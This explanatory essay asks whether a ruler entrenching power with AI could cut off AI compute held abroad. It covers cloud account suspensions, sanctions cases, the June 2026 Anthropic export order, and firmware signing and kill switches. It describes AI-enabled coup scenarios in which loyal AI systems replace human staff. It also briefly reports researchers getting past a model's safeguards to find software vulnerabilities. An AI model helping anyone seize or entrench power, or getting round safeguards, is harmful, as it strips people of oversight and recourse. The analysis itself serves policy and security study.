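# Could a ruler who controls the supply chain shut down AI compute held abroad?

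## What an offshore compute reserve is and what could cut it off

An offshore compute reserve is a stock of AI chips, and the data centers that house them, located outside an entrencher's territory, that the entrencher's opponents can use. An entrencher is a ruler or ruling group that is using AI to make its own power permanent. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) defines compute as the specialized chips, data centers and infrastructure that AI systems need.

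The reserve is mostly an idea so far. The nearest precedent is a commercial deal that France and the United Arab Emirates made in February 2025, when they signed a framework for a one-gigawatt AI data center in France for the UAE's use, with "virtual data embassies" in both countries. Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* presents the deal as a way for the UAE to get low-carbon computing power it cannot yet generate at home. The deal was not meant to protect against a tyrant, but it shows that one state will host another's machines.

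Chips kept abroad are beyond the reach of the entrencher's police. But they still need software, spare parts, power equipment and, in time, replacements, and a handful of countries supply most of these. An entrencher who rules one of those countries might be able to shut the chips down through orders to domestic firms.

### Why compute abroad might matter

Even dictators need soldiers to follow orders, civil servants to administer, and workers to keep the economy going. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, argues that AI could end this dependence. A leader could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to him or her. Strikes and civil disobedience would then lose their force, because AI would do the strikers' work, and eventually the leader could replace even the allies who helped with the takeover. The AI systems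 could go on pursuing the leader's goals indefinitely. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) similarly argues that authoritarian states have historically needed skilled workers, who may demand political rights, and strong armies, which may become rival centers of power. AI could loosen both constraints. Another Forethought essay, *Persistent Path-Dependence*, lists institutions enforced by human-level AI among the developments that are fairly likely in the coming decades and could have extremely long-lasting effects.

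Some researchers on digital repression are more skeptical. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues that when real threats are rare, even an accurate system produces mostly false alarms. If a system scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, and is right 99 percent of the time, it will catch most of the ten but also flag roughly 10,000 innocent people. Police will cause resentment if they pursue every alert, but the system will go unused if they ignore them. Citizens also learn to avoid the behavior that gets them flagged, and local officials enter flattering numbers into the system. *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Lian, 2026) adds that a ruler who uses surveillance still needs enforcers, who can shirk, defect or disobey.

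These objections are strong against existing regimes but weaker against Forethought's scenario, which assumes AI better than top human experts and robots that replace soldiers. A regime that needs no henchmen doesn't have to fear their defection, and one that no longer needs its citizens' labor can punish a great many innocent people with little harm to itself. The disagreement therefore depends on how much AI takes over the work of ruling, which evidence from today's surveillance systems can't settle. A reserve is probably worth most in intermediate cases, where AI has made a regime very hard to remove but opponents who could use the machines survive at home or abroad.

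Forethought treats exclusive access to powerful AI as one of the main dangers and advises developers to share capabilities with several independent parties. It does not propose a reserve, but its advice can be extended into a case for one, because shared access is worth little if all the machines are where one ruler can seize them. In May 2025, almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. They also note that nobody can stockpile AI capabilities. Unlike stored grain, a compute reserve is useful only while it runs.

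Egan argues that know-how spreads easily, but governments can control compute because it is physical and comes through a narrow, specialized supply chain. That control could let a host state hold a reserve, but it could also let a supplier's government cut off supplies to that reserve.

### What is inside a data center

An AI data center is a warehouse of accelerators and the equipment needed to run and cool them. An accelerator is a chip built for AI computation. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) designed by the American company Nvidia. Several accelerators sit in a server with ordinary processors, memory and storage, and fast links join the servers so that thousands of chips can work on one job. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips by December 2025, or more than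 200 megawatts of computing capacity.

None of this hardware works without software, and the software comes in layers with different owners:

- **Firmware** is the low-level code that a chip needs in order to start and run. The maker usually signs it cryptographically, and the chip checks the signature before loading it, so outsiders cannot easily write a replacement.
- **Drivers** run on the server's ordinary processor and pass work to the accelerator. They usually come from the chip's designer.
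- **The control plane** handles accounts, permissions and machine management. It determines who can log in and which machines start. Some operators run their own on site; customers of a large cloud company generally depend on the company's.

The building's transformers and switchgear bring in electricity, and backup generators cover outages. Almost all of that electricity turns into heat, which pumps, chillers and fans have to remove. Fiber-optic lines connect the site to its users.

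The layers fail in different ways when a supplier withdraws. Firmware and drivers already on a machine usually keep working without updates, unless they are designed to stop when a license expires or on a remote command. A control plane hosted abroad can become unavailable within hours. A broken pump becomes a problem once the spare has also failed.

*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) criticizes accounts of sovereignty that look only at data or software, because they treat infrastructure as unlimited and interchangeable. It ties sovereignty instead to operational control, which means that people on site can observe the system, make decisions, check them and act. A good test for a reserve is whether its on-site staff could still do all of this on the day every foreign supplier stopped responding.

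They would also need AI models to run on the reserve. Copies already on its disks would survive a cutoff, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that a locally hosted model falls behind without continued access to its provider.

### Location, owner, operator and supplier

The phrase "a country's compute" covers four separate facts: where the machines are, who owns them, who runs them, and whose law binds the firms that supply them. These can involve different countries, though people often speak as if only one were involved.

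Suppose a Malaysian company owns a cluster in Malaysia and hires a Singaporean firm to run it. An American company designed the accelerators, and a Taiwanese company manufactured them. Four states then have some control over the cluster. Malaysia can send inspectors or cut the power. Singapore can order the operator to lock out users. The United States can order the chip designer to stop sending updates and products. Taiwan can stop the export of replacement chips.

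International law recognizes more than one basis for these claims. Under the territorial principle, a state has authority over conduct in its territory, and under the nationality principle, it has authority over its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad. A supplier jurisdiction, meaning a state whose law binds a firm the reserve depends on, can therefore affect the reserve wherever it is located. The United States goes further and applies its export controls to some foreign-made goods that incorporate American technology.

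*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) measured who operates data centers outside the United States, using public information on 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects but 48 percent of the total by investment value. Among projects with reported AI uses, they operated 27 percent by number and 56 percent by value. Chinese companies operated 5 percent of the total by value, which is probably an underestimate because China publishes so little.

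These are rough numbers. Investment value stands in for computing capacity, and the team could not identify an operator for 36 percent of the value. The study probably understates foreign dependence in one respect, because it did not count companies that supplied only hardware as operators. A cluster with a local operator and American-designed chips would fall outside the American 48 percent. *AI Compute Sovereignty*, a study from the universities of Oxford and Aalto, accounts for the chip vendor's nationality as well as the data center's location and owner. Location alone narrows the choice of host. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of 225 public cloud regions (clusters of large linked data centers) had AI accelerators. Those 132 were in just 33 countries, only 24 of which had infrastructure for training AI models.

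A legal claim does not by itself give control. Richardson and colleagues note that the outcome depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and agreements between governments. An entrencher can jail the executives of a company headquartered at home but has no direct way to make the Malaysian owner obey an order. Local employees of a foreign operator fall somewhere in between, since their employer answers to one government and they live under another.

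Distance doesn't make a site safe either. According to Brookings' *The National Security Implications of Building Frontier AI Data Centers Overseas*, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the Middle East on March 1, 2026. Such an attack is a different danger from a cutoff, which is the deliberate withdrawal of a service, update, part or product.

### Weaponized interdependence

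A government can hurt people it does not rule by giving orders to companies under its jurisdiction. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) gives the standard explanation, which starts from the shape of economic networks. Newcomers tend to connect to whoever already has the most connections, services become more valuable as more people use them, and the firms in the middle learn faster than the rest. As a result, a few hubs end up handling most of the traffic. SWIFT, the cooperative near Brussels that carries payment messages between banks, linked about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 and some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. Its founders wanted only to replace the telex, but the network also gave governments a means of coercion.

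A state with authority over a hub can shut others out or penalize their use of it, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It can also gather information from what passes through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every inmate.

An entrencher could use both denial and watching against a reserve. Denying it logins, updates and parts is the obvious threat, but watching it may be more useful early on. From license renewals, driver downloads, support requests and orders for spare parts, the entrencher could learn where the reserve is, how large it is and which components are failing. That would make it much easier to choose what to withhold.

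Farrell and Newman argue that to use a hub against others, a state needs both jurisdiction over it and domestic laws and agencies that can compel it to act. They found that the United States, with its allies, could use SWIFT both to monitor banks and to cut them off. The United States could also conduct surveillance over the internet, but it lacked the domestic institutions to demand that other states be shut out.

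That limit has since weakened. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic complied by disabling them for everyone, and the administration later reversed the order. Chavez (2026), in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, describes this as the first time the government had used export controls to pull a working AI model off the market. (The title uses "kill switch" to mean a legal power to order a cutoff, but the phrase can also mean a function that lets someone stop a device remotely.) The episode is only partial evidence about a reserve, because it concerned a hosted service rather than hardware in someone else's building. It does suggest that institutional restraint is unreliable, since an entrencher has, almost by definition, already got past the courts and legislators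 who would have objected.

Chavez argues that Europe's plans to favor European-owned cloud services would give limited protection against a cutoff, since those services may still rely on American chips, software, models and updates.

The theory has limits that favor the reserve. Farrell and Newman exclude ordinary commodity markets with many suppliers, which implies that a cutoff should disrupt the supply of accelerators much more than that of cable or cooling fans. When hubs lie in several jurisdictions, those states may have to act together. Phillips-Robins and colleagues name three concentrated suppliers: Nvidia (United States), the chip manufacturer TSMC (Taiwan) and the toolmaker ASML (the Netherlands). Networks also change over time. Before the First World War, Britain dominated the world's submarine telegraph cables, and Germany responded by trying to develop wireless.

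Foreign Affairs' *The Weaponized World Economy* argues that the United States must now defend itself against rival powers that can exploit chokepoints of their own. China refines roughly 90 percent of the world's rare earth minerals and has already restricted their export, according to Just Security. An entrencher in Beijing would use different tools than one in Washington, and either might face retaliation.

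*The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence in terms of gaining a bargaining advantage. This fits the case badly, because an entrencher facing a hostile reserve may have nothing to bargain for. In that case, a cutoff should be judged by how much useful computing the reserve can still do, rather than by the usual test of sanctions, which is whether the target gave in.

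### Three degrees of neutralization

An entrencher can neutralize a reserve by shutting it down or by leaving it to wear out. In the most drastic case, within hours or days of the cutoff, users cannot log in or the chips no longer start. In a slower case, the machines still work after the cutoff, but parts fail, nobody can replace them, and capacity shrinks over months or years.

In the remaining case, the reserve keeps running but becomes too small to matter. Suppose it starts with a tenth of the entrencher's compute and gets no new chips, while the entrencher's stock doubles every year. After three years the reserve has one-eightieth of the entrencher's compute, even if none of its chips have failed.

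Whether one-eightieth is too small depends on the job. Egan cites research showing that better algorithms halve the compute needed to train a model of given ability about every eight months. Over the same three years, the compute needed falls roughly 23-fold, so a frozen reserve with access to the new methods could train much better models than it could at first. The reserve might be enough for work with a fixed requirement, such as translating documents or running a secure communications service. The ratio matters more in a direct contest, such as breaking into networks that the entrencher's AI defends, and the entrencher can use better algorithms too.

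The following sections run roughly from the fastest cutoff to the slowest, beginning with cloud accounts and ending with the machines that make chips. Nearly all the evidence comes from export enforcement, sanctions, disputes over digital sovereignty and records of hardware failure, rather than from attempts to neutralize a reserve. These are imperfect comparisons. The governments involved usually had some reason to protect their companies' reputation as reliable suppliers, which an entrencher may not share, and many of their targets had not spent years preparing to be cut off.

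## Cloud accounts, licenses and remote administration

The quickest way for a ruler to cut off customers abroad from compute they rent is to order their cloud provider to close their accounts, which requires no physical access to the machines. A court may later find the order unlawful, but the customers can lose weeks or months of service in the meantime.

### From order to suspended account

Chavez describes two main bodies of law that American officials can use. Sanctions, mostly under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, let the Treasury Department bar American firms from dealing with a named person or organization. Export controls let the Commerce Department require a license to supply US technology to particular countries or buyers, or for particular uses. Rudolph (2025), in *A ‘Kill Switch’ Could Shutter Europe’s Access to US Tech*, adds that a president could take a cruder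 approach and threaten the federal contracts of any provider that keeps serving an unwanted customer.

The European Union freezes the assets of people and companies on its sanctions lists and forbids anyone under its jurisdiction to supply them with "economic resources." Christakis (2025), in *When Governments Pull the Plug*, notes that official EU guidance counts services among those resources. A freeze can therefore cover a cloud subscription even if the text of the sanctions doesn't mention computers.

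Sanctions law fits cloud services better than export law does. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that US sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, whereas the Commerce Department had long treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) traces that position to three advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill pending in June 2026, would give the department explicit power over remote access. The department acted without it in the Anthropic case described below.

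Once an order arrives, the provider's lawyers have to work out whom it covers and how long the company has to comply. The time allowed varies widely, and Anthropic got none in June. The Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, gave firms about 30 days in *General License No. 12* (2026) to wind down dealings with parties it had blocked under its International Criminal Court program. Washington gave American companies six months when it sanctioned the whole court in October 2026, according to Quell (2026) in *‘Piece by piece’*.

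An administrator can disable a customer's account in minutes, and legal risk can push a provider to do it. DutchNews.nl (2025) reported that the 2025 US order against the International Criminal Court's prosecutor threatened fines and prison for anyone who gave him "financial, material, or technological support." Because a provider risks a lawsuit if it wrongly cuts off a customer but prosecution if it wrongly keeps serving one, its lawyers tend to read an order broadly. Christakis argues that the safest course for a multinational whose staff and code cross several borders can be to suspend service everywhere and sort out the law afterward.

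### What a cluster loses

A customer whose account is suspended may lose the sign-in service, the tools that start and schedule jobs, stored data, and technical support. How much each loss matters depends on who owns the machines and what is running on them.

Training a large model is one long job spread over many chips that constantly exchange results, so a single failed chip can halt the run. The software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained model, and restarts from it after a fault. Inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests, usually runs as many separate copies, so if one server fails, the others keep working.

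None of the cutoffs described below hit a large AI cluster, so the following table is inferred from how clusters work. The first row covers rented machines. The other rows assume the customer owns the machines but depends on a foreign provider for the service in question.

| What the provider withdraws | Effect on training | Effect on inference |
|---|---|---|
| The rented machines | Stops at once | Stops at once |
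| Sign-in service | The current run continues, but staff cannot repair it or start another once their sessions expire | Servers keep running, but anyone who signs in through the service loses access |
| Job scheduling and machine management | The run continues until a fault, then needs a manual restart | Capacity shrinks as servers fail and nothing replaces them |
| Stored data and checkpoints | Stops when the job next has to read or save | Continues while the model is in memory, but a restarted server has nothing to load |
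| Support and updates | Slower repairs, growing security risk | Slower repairs, growing security risk |

An owner can prepare for most of this cheaply by setting up administrator accounts that work without the foreign service and keeping local copies of the data. A renter can also keep copies, but needs other computers to use them on. Thousands of spare accelerators are hard to find at short notice, especially if the other large providers are subject to the same government.

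### What happened to customers who lost service

In October 2019 Adobe announced it would shut off its design and document software throughout Venezuela to comply with a US executive order. Christakis writes that within weeks the company had talked to the US government, obtained a license and restored service.

Amsterdam Trade Bank went bankrupt in April 2022 while still solvent, although the EU had not sanctioned it. The bank was Dutch, but its parent was Russia's Alfa Bank, which the United States and Britain had sanctioned. Deutsche Bank, ING and UBS blocked the Dutch bank's accounts, and many of its digital suppliers told it they could not continue serving it. An offshore compute reserve could fail the same way if its operator could not pay for electricity, even if its software still worked.

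President Trump sanctioned Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, in February 2025, after the court issued an arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account. He moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service, according to JusticeInfo. Microsoft said it had been in touch with the court throughout the process that led to his disconnection, and that it had never suspended its services to the court.

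In February 2026 a Microsoft executive, Hugh Milward, went further and told a committee of the British Parliament that the court, not Microsoft, had made the decision. The company later apologized and asked the committee to correct the record, as Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence* summarizes. According to Chavez, the correction followed reports that Microsoft had warned the court to disconnect Khan or lose service entirely. If those reports are right, Microsoft could truthfully say it had never suspended the court, because the threat had been enough to make the court disconnect Khan. A reserve that shares a provider with a sanctioned person could face the same ultimatum.

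The court started looking for other suppliers. It planned to replace its Microsoft workplace software with openDesk, a German alternative, according to heise online's *International Criminal Court Kicks Out Microsoft*. In September 2026, as Washington prepared wider sanctions, Azernews' *Microsoft ends cooperation with ICC* (2026) reported that Microsoft had stopped working with the court altogether. This evidence is weak, because Azernews was relaying a Russian news agency's account of a defense lawyer's remarks. The Russian technology outlet CNews reported the same month that ProcoliX, a Dutch provider of cloud services and secure email, had also dropped its contracts with the court for fear of US sanctions. If true, this is more worrying for a reserve, because ProcoliX is European and the US had not yet sanctioned the court as a whole.

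In July 2025 the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil company of which Russia's Rosneft owned 49.13 percent. Within days Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and other office services. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, arguing that neither Indian nor American law required the suspension. Microsoft restored the services just before the hearing, days after the cutoff, and said it was discussing continuity of service with the EU. Christakis found no public evidence that the EU had ordered either the suspension or the restoration. He thinks the sanctions listing alone probably made Microsoft's European operations cautious.

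#### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

Anthropic shut down Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after receiving a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dated June 12, 2026. The letter required a license for any access by foreign nationals and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's account in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic received it at 5:21 p.m. Eastern, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Late the same day, Amazon's cloud unit said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions," LBC (2026) reported.

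Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off Americans too because it could not reliably check nationality in real time. It identifies the trigger as a report in which Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic tested weaker models and found they could identify the same vulnerabilities.

Service came back in stages. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a June 26 letter that allowed a list of approved organizations to use Mythos 5. On June 30 Lutnick wrote that a license was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and Anthropic restored access the next day, after an outage of about 19 days. In exchange, the government got an improved filter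 against the reported technique and a promise of expanded early access to future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose controls if "circumstances change" or Anthropic broke its commitments, Noqta (2026) reported.

The order's legal basis was weak, but that made little practical difference. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department regularly sends companies confidential letters telling them that a particular export now needs a license, but had never sent one this broad. The provision Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in a few countries, including China and Russia, while the order covered foreigners everywhere. On June 18, Rep. Liccardo's office asked in its *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) whether the department had followed the required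 notice process. A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23. The department's export-control chief later told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the order or needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic publicly disagreed with the order but complied within hours, and service returned through negotiation with the government.

Anthropic's customers kept their data and access to the company's other models. A reserve that ran other work on its own chips but relied on Anthropic's servers for its best model would have lost that model overnight.

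#### How far the cases carry over

The speed of these cutoffs is a better guide to an entrencher's options than how long they lasted. Adobe and Anthropic restored service once the government responsible agreed, and Microsoft restored Nayara's while it was in talks with the EU. An entrencher who wants the reserve to stay shut down has no reason to grant a license, so the outcome would probably be closer to Amsterdam Trade Bank's.

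Nayara's lawsuit is some evidence to the contrary. Microsoft does not want to lose its business in India, and a state hosting a reserve could use its courts to put similar pressure on a provider. But the EU was probably not determined to keep Nayara offline. The host's courts would have much less influence over a company if an entrencher was ready to jail the company's executives at home.

Rudolph considered an American cutoff of Europe a remote possibility because it would damage the alliance and the market position of American technology companies. But he thought a cutoff was legally feasible, at least in the short term, and noted that most court challenges to the use of emergency economic powers have failed.

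### Sovereign clouds against a binding order

American providers have responded to European fears with sovereign clouds, which limit a foreign government's or parent company's control over a customer's systems. The designs differ a good deal in how well they would resist that control.

Amazon Web Services staffs its European Sovereign Cloud with EU residents, is gradually moving to EU citizens only, and has given the service its own management and infrastructure. A US order would still bind Amazon, which owns the business and could tell it to close an account. European employees might refuse, and European law might protect them, but they would then have to run a very complicated system without Amazon's engineers. Amazon also says the service can keep operating through a "connectivity interruption" with the rest of the world. That would help if someone cut a cable, but it is less clear what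 would happen if Amazon itself ordered the shutdown.

Customer-held encryption keys protect against spying more than against cutoffs. If only the customer holds the key, the provider can hand over only encrypted files. But the machines can still be shut off, and a customer who has the key but no copy of the files then loses the data too. Chavez notes that ordinary encryption does not by itself protect data that a service has to process, and that confidential computing, which protects data during processing, does not yet fully protect large-scale training. An entrencher might therefore learn a good deal from a reserve that trains models on a rented cloud.

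Microsoft keeps a copy of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if a government forces the company to stop service. The ruler could not easily destroy that copy, but the partners would still need suitable hardware and engineers who understood the code. They might also need a local law allowing them to use it over Microsoft's objection. Even then, restarting a large cloud would probably take months. The code would be most useful to partners who had already practiced with it. Microsoft has also pledged to challenge suspension orders in court, but service would still stop unless a judge quickly blocked the order.

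Disconnected systems are the hardest for a provider to shut down remotely. Google and Oracle sell air-gapped clouds, which have no connection to the outside world, and Microsoft offers a version of its office software for such networks. Once the system is installed, the provider cannot send it a shutdown command and can only withhold updates, support and new licenses. A disconnected system can still shut itself down when its license runs out, so the customer needs to know whether the software checks for an expiry date. Christakis warns that isolated systems also duplicate fixed costs, miss out on rapid worldwide security fixes, and still depend on outsiders for updates and certificates.

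Providers have made broad promises, such as Microsoft's in April 2025 to "uphold Europe's digital resilience regardless of geopolitical and trade volatility." Chavez replies that a sanctions order overrides any contract, so these measures can slow a cutoff, make it harder to hide and give a partner grounds to challenge it, but can't stop it. He is right about any service that the provider still operates. His claim seems too strong for an air-gapped system already in the customer's building, where the machines would keep running after an order, though their software would become outdated. None of the cases above tested a sovereign cloud, so for now both sides are relying on design documents and law.

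### Europe's Cloud and AI Development Act

The European Commission wants to change who owns the provider. Its proposed Cloud and AI Development Act is part of a package presented in June 2026 with the stated aim that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems. As Chavez describes it, the act would sort cloud and AI services into four levels of assurance, with the lowest requiring infrastructure in the EU and the highest requiring control of the full supply chain, free of interference by outside countries. Government agencies would have to use higher levels for more sensitive work, which would sometimes mean replacing a foreign service with a European one. The act could exclude American companies from the middle levels, although the Commission could still certify some non-European providers.

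Some governments already treat the ownership of cloud providers as a security issue. In May 2026 the Dutch government blocked the American company Kyndryl from buying Solvinity, a Dutch firm that hosts the infrastructure for the country's digital identity system, according to Jones Day's *Dutch Government Blocks U.S. Acquisition of Cloud Provider* (2026).

European ownership removes the simplest route for a cutoff, because an entrencher in Washington could not order an independent Dutch company around the way it could Microsoft. But it could still frighten the company, as ProcoliX's withdrawal suggests. Chavez gives a starker example from banking. In February 2026, the US Treasury proposed cutting the Swiss bank MBaer off from the American financial system. The next day, the bank dropped its appeal against a Swiss order revoking its license and went into liquidation. The Treasury never finalized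 the measure.

The EU's blocking statute can forbid European companies to comply with foreign sanctions. Quell reports that the Dutch foreign minister called it the "nuclear option" when his government was preparing for the sanctions on the court. The statute would give a provider at risk of sanctions a reason to keep providing service, but the provider would then have to risk one government's penalties or the other's. A company that earns most of its money in the United States might well accept the European fine.

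Chavez prefers that Washington limit its own power to cut off service. The rules would allow a cutoff only on narrow grounds, require advance notice, and keep service running for hospitals and other essential users, and they would eventually be written into statute. He sees the American supply assurance to the United Arab Emirates as a possible model. Such rules would do little to protect a reserve of compute held abroad, since a ruler trying to entrench himself could repeal or ignore them. Chavez notes that an administration can revoke overnight a promise made by executive order.

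### Rented and self-run clusters

When a British member of Parliament asked how safe it was to depend on American technology, Milward replied that Microsoft's infrastructure in the UK "is not on wheels" (House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). The data centers would stay, but he also told the committee that the software acting as the data center's operating system was Microsoft's own. At the same hearing, a manager from CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI computing, described its own similar software layer, which customers use to build and run models.

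A host government that seized such a building would therefore hold the machines without the software that manages them. Its engineers could try to erase the servers and install other software, but they would have to learn the site without help from the people who built it, and signed firmware might stop them altogether. Converting a seized cloud region is probably possible in some cases, but a reserve that depends on it could be unusable for a long time.

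In a self-run cluster, the owner's staff hold the administrator passwords and operate the control plane on site. Most of the software they need can be free and open-source. Linux runs the servers, Slurm or Kubernetes assigns jobs to them, and PyTorch is a common framework for training models. Open-source programs can also handle sign-in, storage and monitoring. Anyone may copy this software, and no company has to approve its continued use. An entrencher could close the websites that distribute it, but couldn't recall the copies already on the reserve's disks.

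A self-run cluster may still depend on commercial software, and the consequences of losing it vary:

- Nvidia's drivers and its CUDA libraries, which let programs use the company's chips, are mostly proprietary. Owners can generally download them free of charge, so after a cutoff they would miss only later fixes and support for newer chips.
- Nvidia's virtual GPU software, which divides one accelerator among several users, borrows licenses from a license server. If a user's virtual machine cannot renew its license, its performance drops. The owner can run the license server on site, but the subscription behind it still expires.
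- VMware's software, which many data centers use to run virtual machines, can refuse to start new ones after a license expires. Existing ones usually continue until someone turns them off.
- Subscriptions such as Red Hat's version of Linux mainly buy updates and support. Servers already running it carry on when the subscription lapses.

Large training clusters often run directly on the hardware without the virtual-machine products, so an owner can design a cluster to avoid the most fragile licenses. Smaller dependencies are easier to miss. A job may download a software package from an American website each time it starts, or a login page may rely on a security certificate that a foreign company has to renew every few months. Owners can find many of these dependencies by disconnecting part of the cluster, setting its clocks forward a year and restarting everything. They then need to get a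 local copy or a replacement for whatever fails to start while suppliers are still willing to help.

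## Disabling chips remotely through firmware

Someone who runs their own cluster and holds every administrator password may still be unable to rewrite the chips' firmware, because only the chips' designer can sign it. A ruler who controls the designer may be able to use this signing power to shut down chips abroad, but that depends mostly on what was built into the chips before the dispute began. Nobody has publicly shown that any AI accelerator on sale contains a remote off-switch. But researchers have published detailed designs for one, usually to help enforce export controls or AI treaties, and a government that built one could later come under the control of a ruler trying to entrench their power.

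### How an accelerator starts

Digital signatures use a pair of keys. The chip designer signs each firmware release with a private key, which it keeps secret. The factory permanently stores the matching public key, or a fingerprint of it, in the silicon. Anyone can check a signature with the public key, but making one requires the private key.

When a server powers up, a process called secure boot begins, in which a small piece of unchangeable code checks the stored firmware's signature. If the check fails, the chip doesn't start. On Nvidia's H100 accelerator, a separate security controller makes the check before the GPU may start, according to product documentation quoted by Petrie (2024) in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*. The firmware then runs on small processors inside the GPU, and the driver loads last. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled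 Guarantees*, report that each Nvidia GPU has 10 to 40 of these processors, some with access to everything on the chip.

A second check, rollback protection, keeps owners from going back to old firmware. The chip stores a minimum version number that can only go up, and it rejects any firmware below that number, even if the firmware has a valid signature. This is usually meant to stop attackers from reinstalling a version with a known flaw.

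Whoever holds the private key therefore decides what firmware the chip can run. A reserve's engineers can't fix a firmware bug or remove a restriction themselves. They could if the key leaked, so an entrencher would have to worry about disloyal employees at the chip designer. Other companies make some of the parts on an accelerator board and sign the firmware for those parts, so control may be split between several firms and governments.

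The signing key cannot by itself stop a chip that is already running. The signature check needs only the public key and the firmware, and both are already on the board. If the designer went out of business, the chip would keep computing and would restart normally after a power cut. To stop it, the entrencher has to get new instructions onto the chip, use a function already on it, or have the chip depend on a permission that expires.

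### A shutdown function hidden in the chip

A secret off-switch takes the most preparation because someone has to add it during design or at the factory, years before anyone uses it. An entrencher would need to plan that far ahead or inherit one from an earlier government's intelligence service.

The trigger also has to reach the chip. Air-gapping a cluster blocks commands sent over the internet, but it doesn't stop a function set to activate on a certain date or one triggered by something in the software or data that staff carry in.

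The known precedents are only loosely similar. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) mentions the long-running suspicion that the US National Security Agency planted subtle weaknesses in two encryption standards. Such weaknesses would have helped with spying rather than shutdown. Some lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, can reportedly be shut down remotely.

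#### China's questions and Nvidia's denial

On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 accelerator. Nvidia had designed the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits, as Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025) explains. The summons came about two weeks after the US government let sales resume.

The regulator pointed out that American lawmakers wanted location tracking in exported chips, the aim of the proposed Chip Security Act. According to TRT World (2025), it also claimed that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were already mature. The statement didn't name the experts or describe a mechanism. The regulator may have confused what the chips do with what researchers had proposed, since Petrie had argued a year earlier that the H100's security features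 could support a licensing system. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) notes that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law.

Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them," according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. In August, the company published a longer post by David Reber Jr., *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which states that Nvidia's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors." Reber argues that a built-in switch would be a single point of failure and would help hackers. His main example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993 with a backdoor for its own use. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and the government's access made users distrust it. Reber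 rejects the comparison with a phone's remote-wipe feature because the phone's owner controls that feature. PC Perspective's *NVIDIA Says No To Backdoors In Their Hardware* (2025) adds that a user can turn off a software feature and the maker can patch it, but neither can do much about a flaw in the hardware.

Nvidia has good commercial reasons not to build a remote kill switch into its chips, because it could lose much of its foreign business if one were proven to exist. It would have the same reasons to deny a switch that did exist. Its denial also covers only the chips as they are now, because Nvidia still signs their firmware and a future government could order it to sign an update that disables them.

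The company has also announced opt-in fleet-monitoring software, which sends data on GPU use, configuration and errors to a portal that Nvidia hosts. The software can't change the GPUs' settings, and Nvidia plans to publish the source code of the part that customers install. An entrencher couldn't use it to shut down a reserve but could use it to watch one, so a reserve would do better to monitor its own chips.

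#### What outsiders can check

Buyers can watch a chip's network traffic, run it for months with no connection, or set the server's clock forward. They can also take a few chips apart and photograph the circuits. These tests can show that a chip works without contacting its maker, but they can't rule out a trigger that the testers never tried.

Aarne and Petrie propose imaging a random sample of finished devices under a future treaty. If inspectors test one in a thousand devices and somebody has tampered with a thousand, they have a 63 percent chance of picking at least one altered device. But those inspectors would have the approved design to compare against. A reserve that buys Nvidia's chips does not, and an H100 contains 80 billion transistors. If the designer had put the disabling function into every chip, any sample would contain it, but inspectors would struggle to recognize it.

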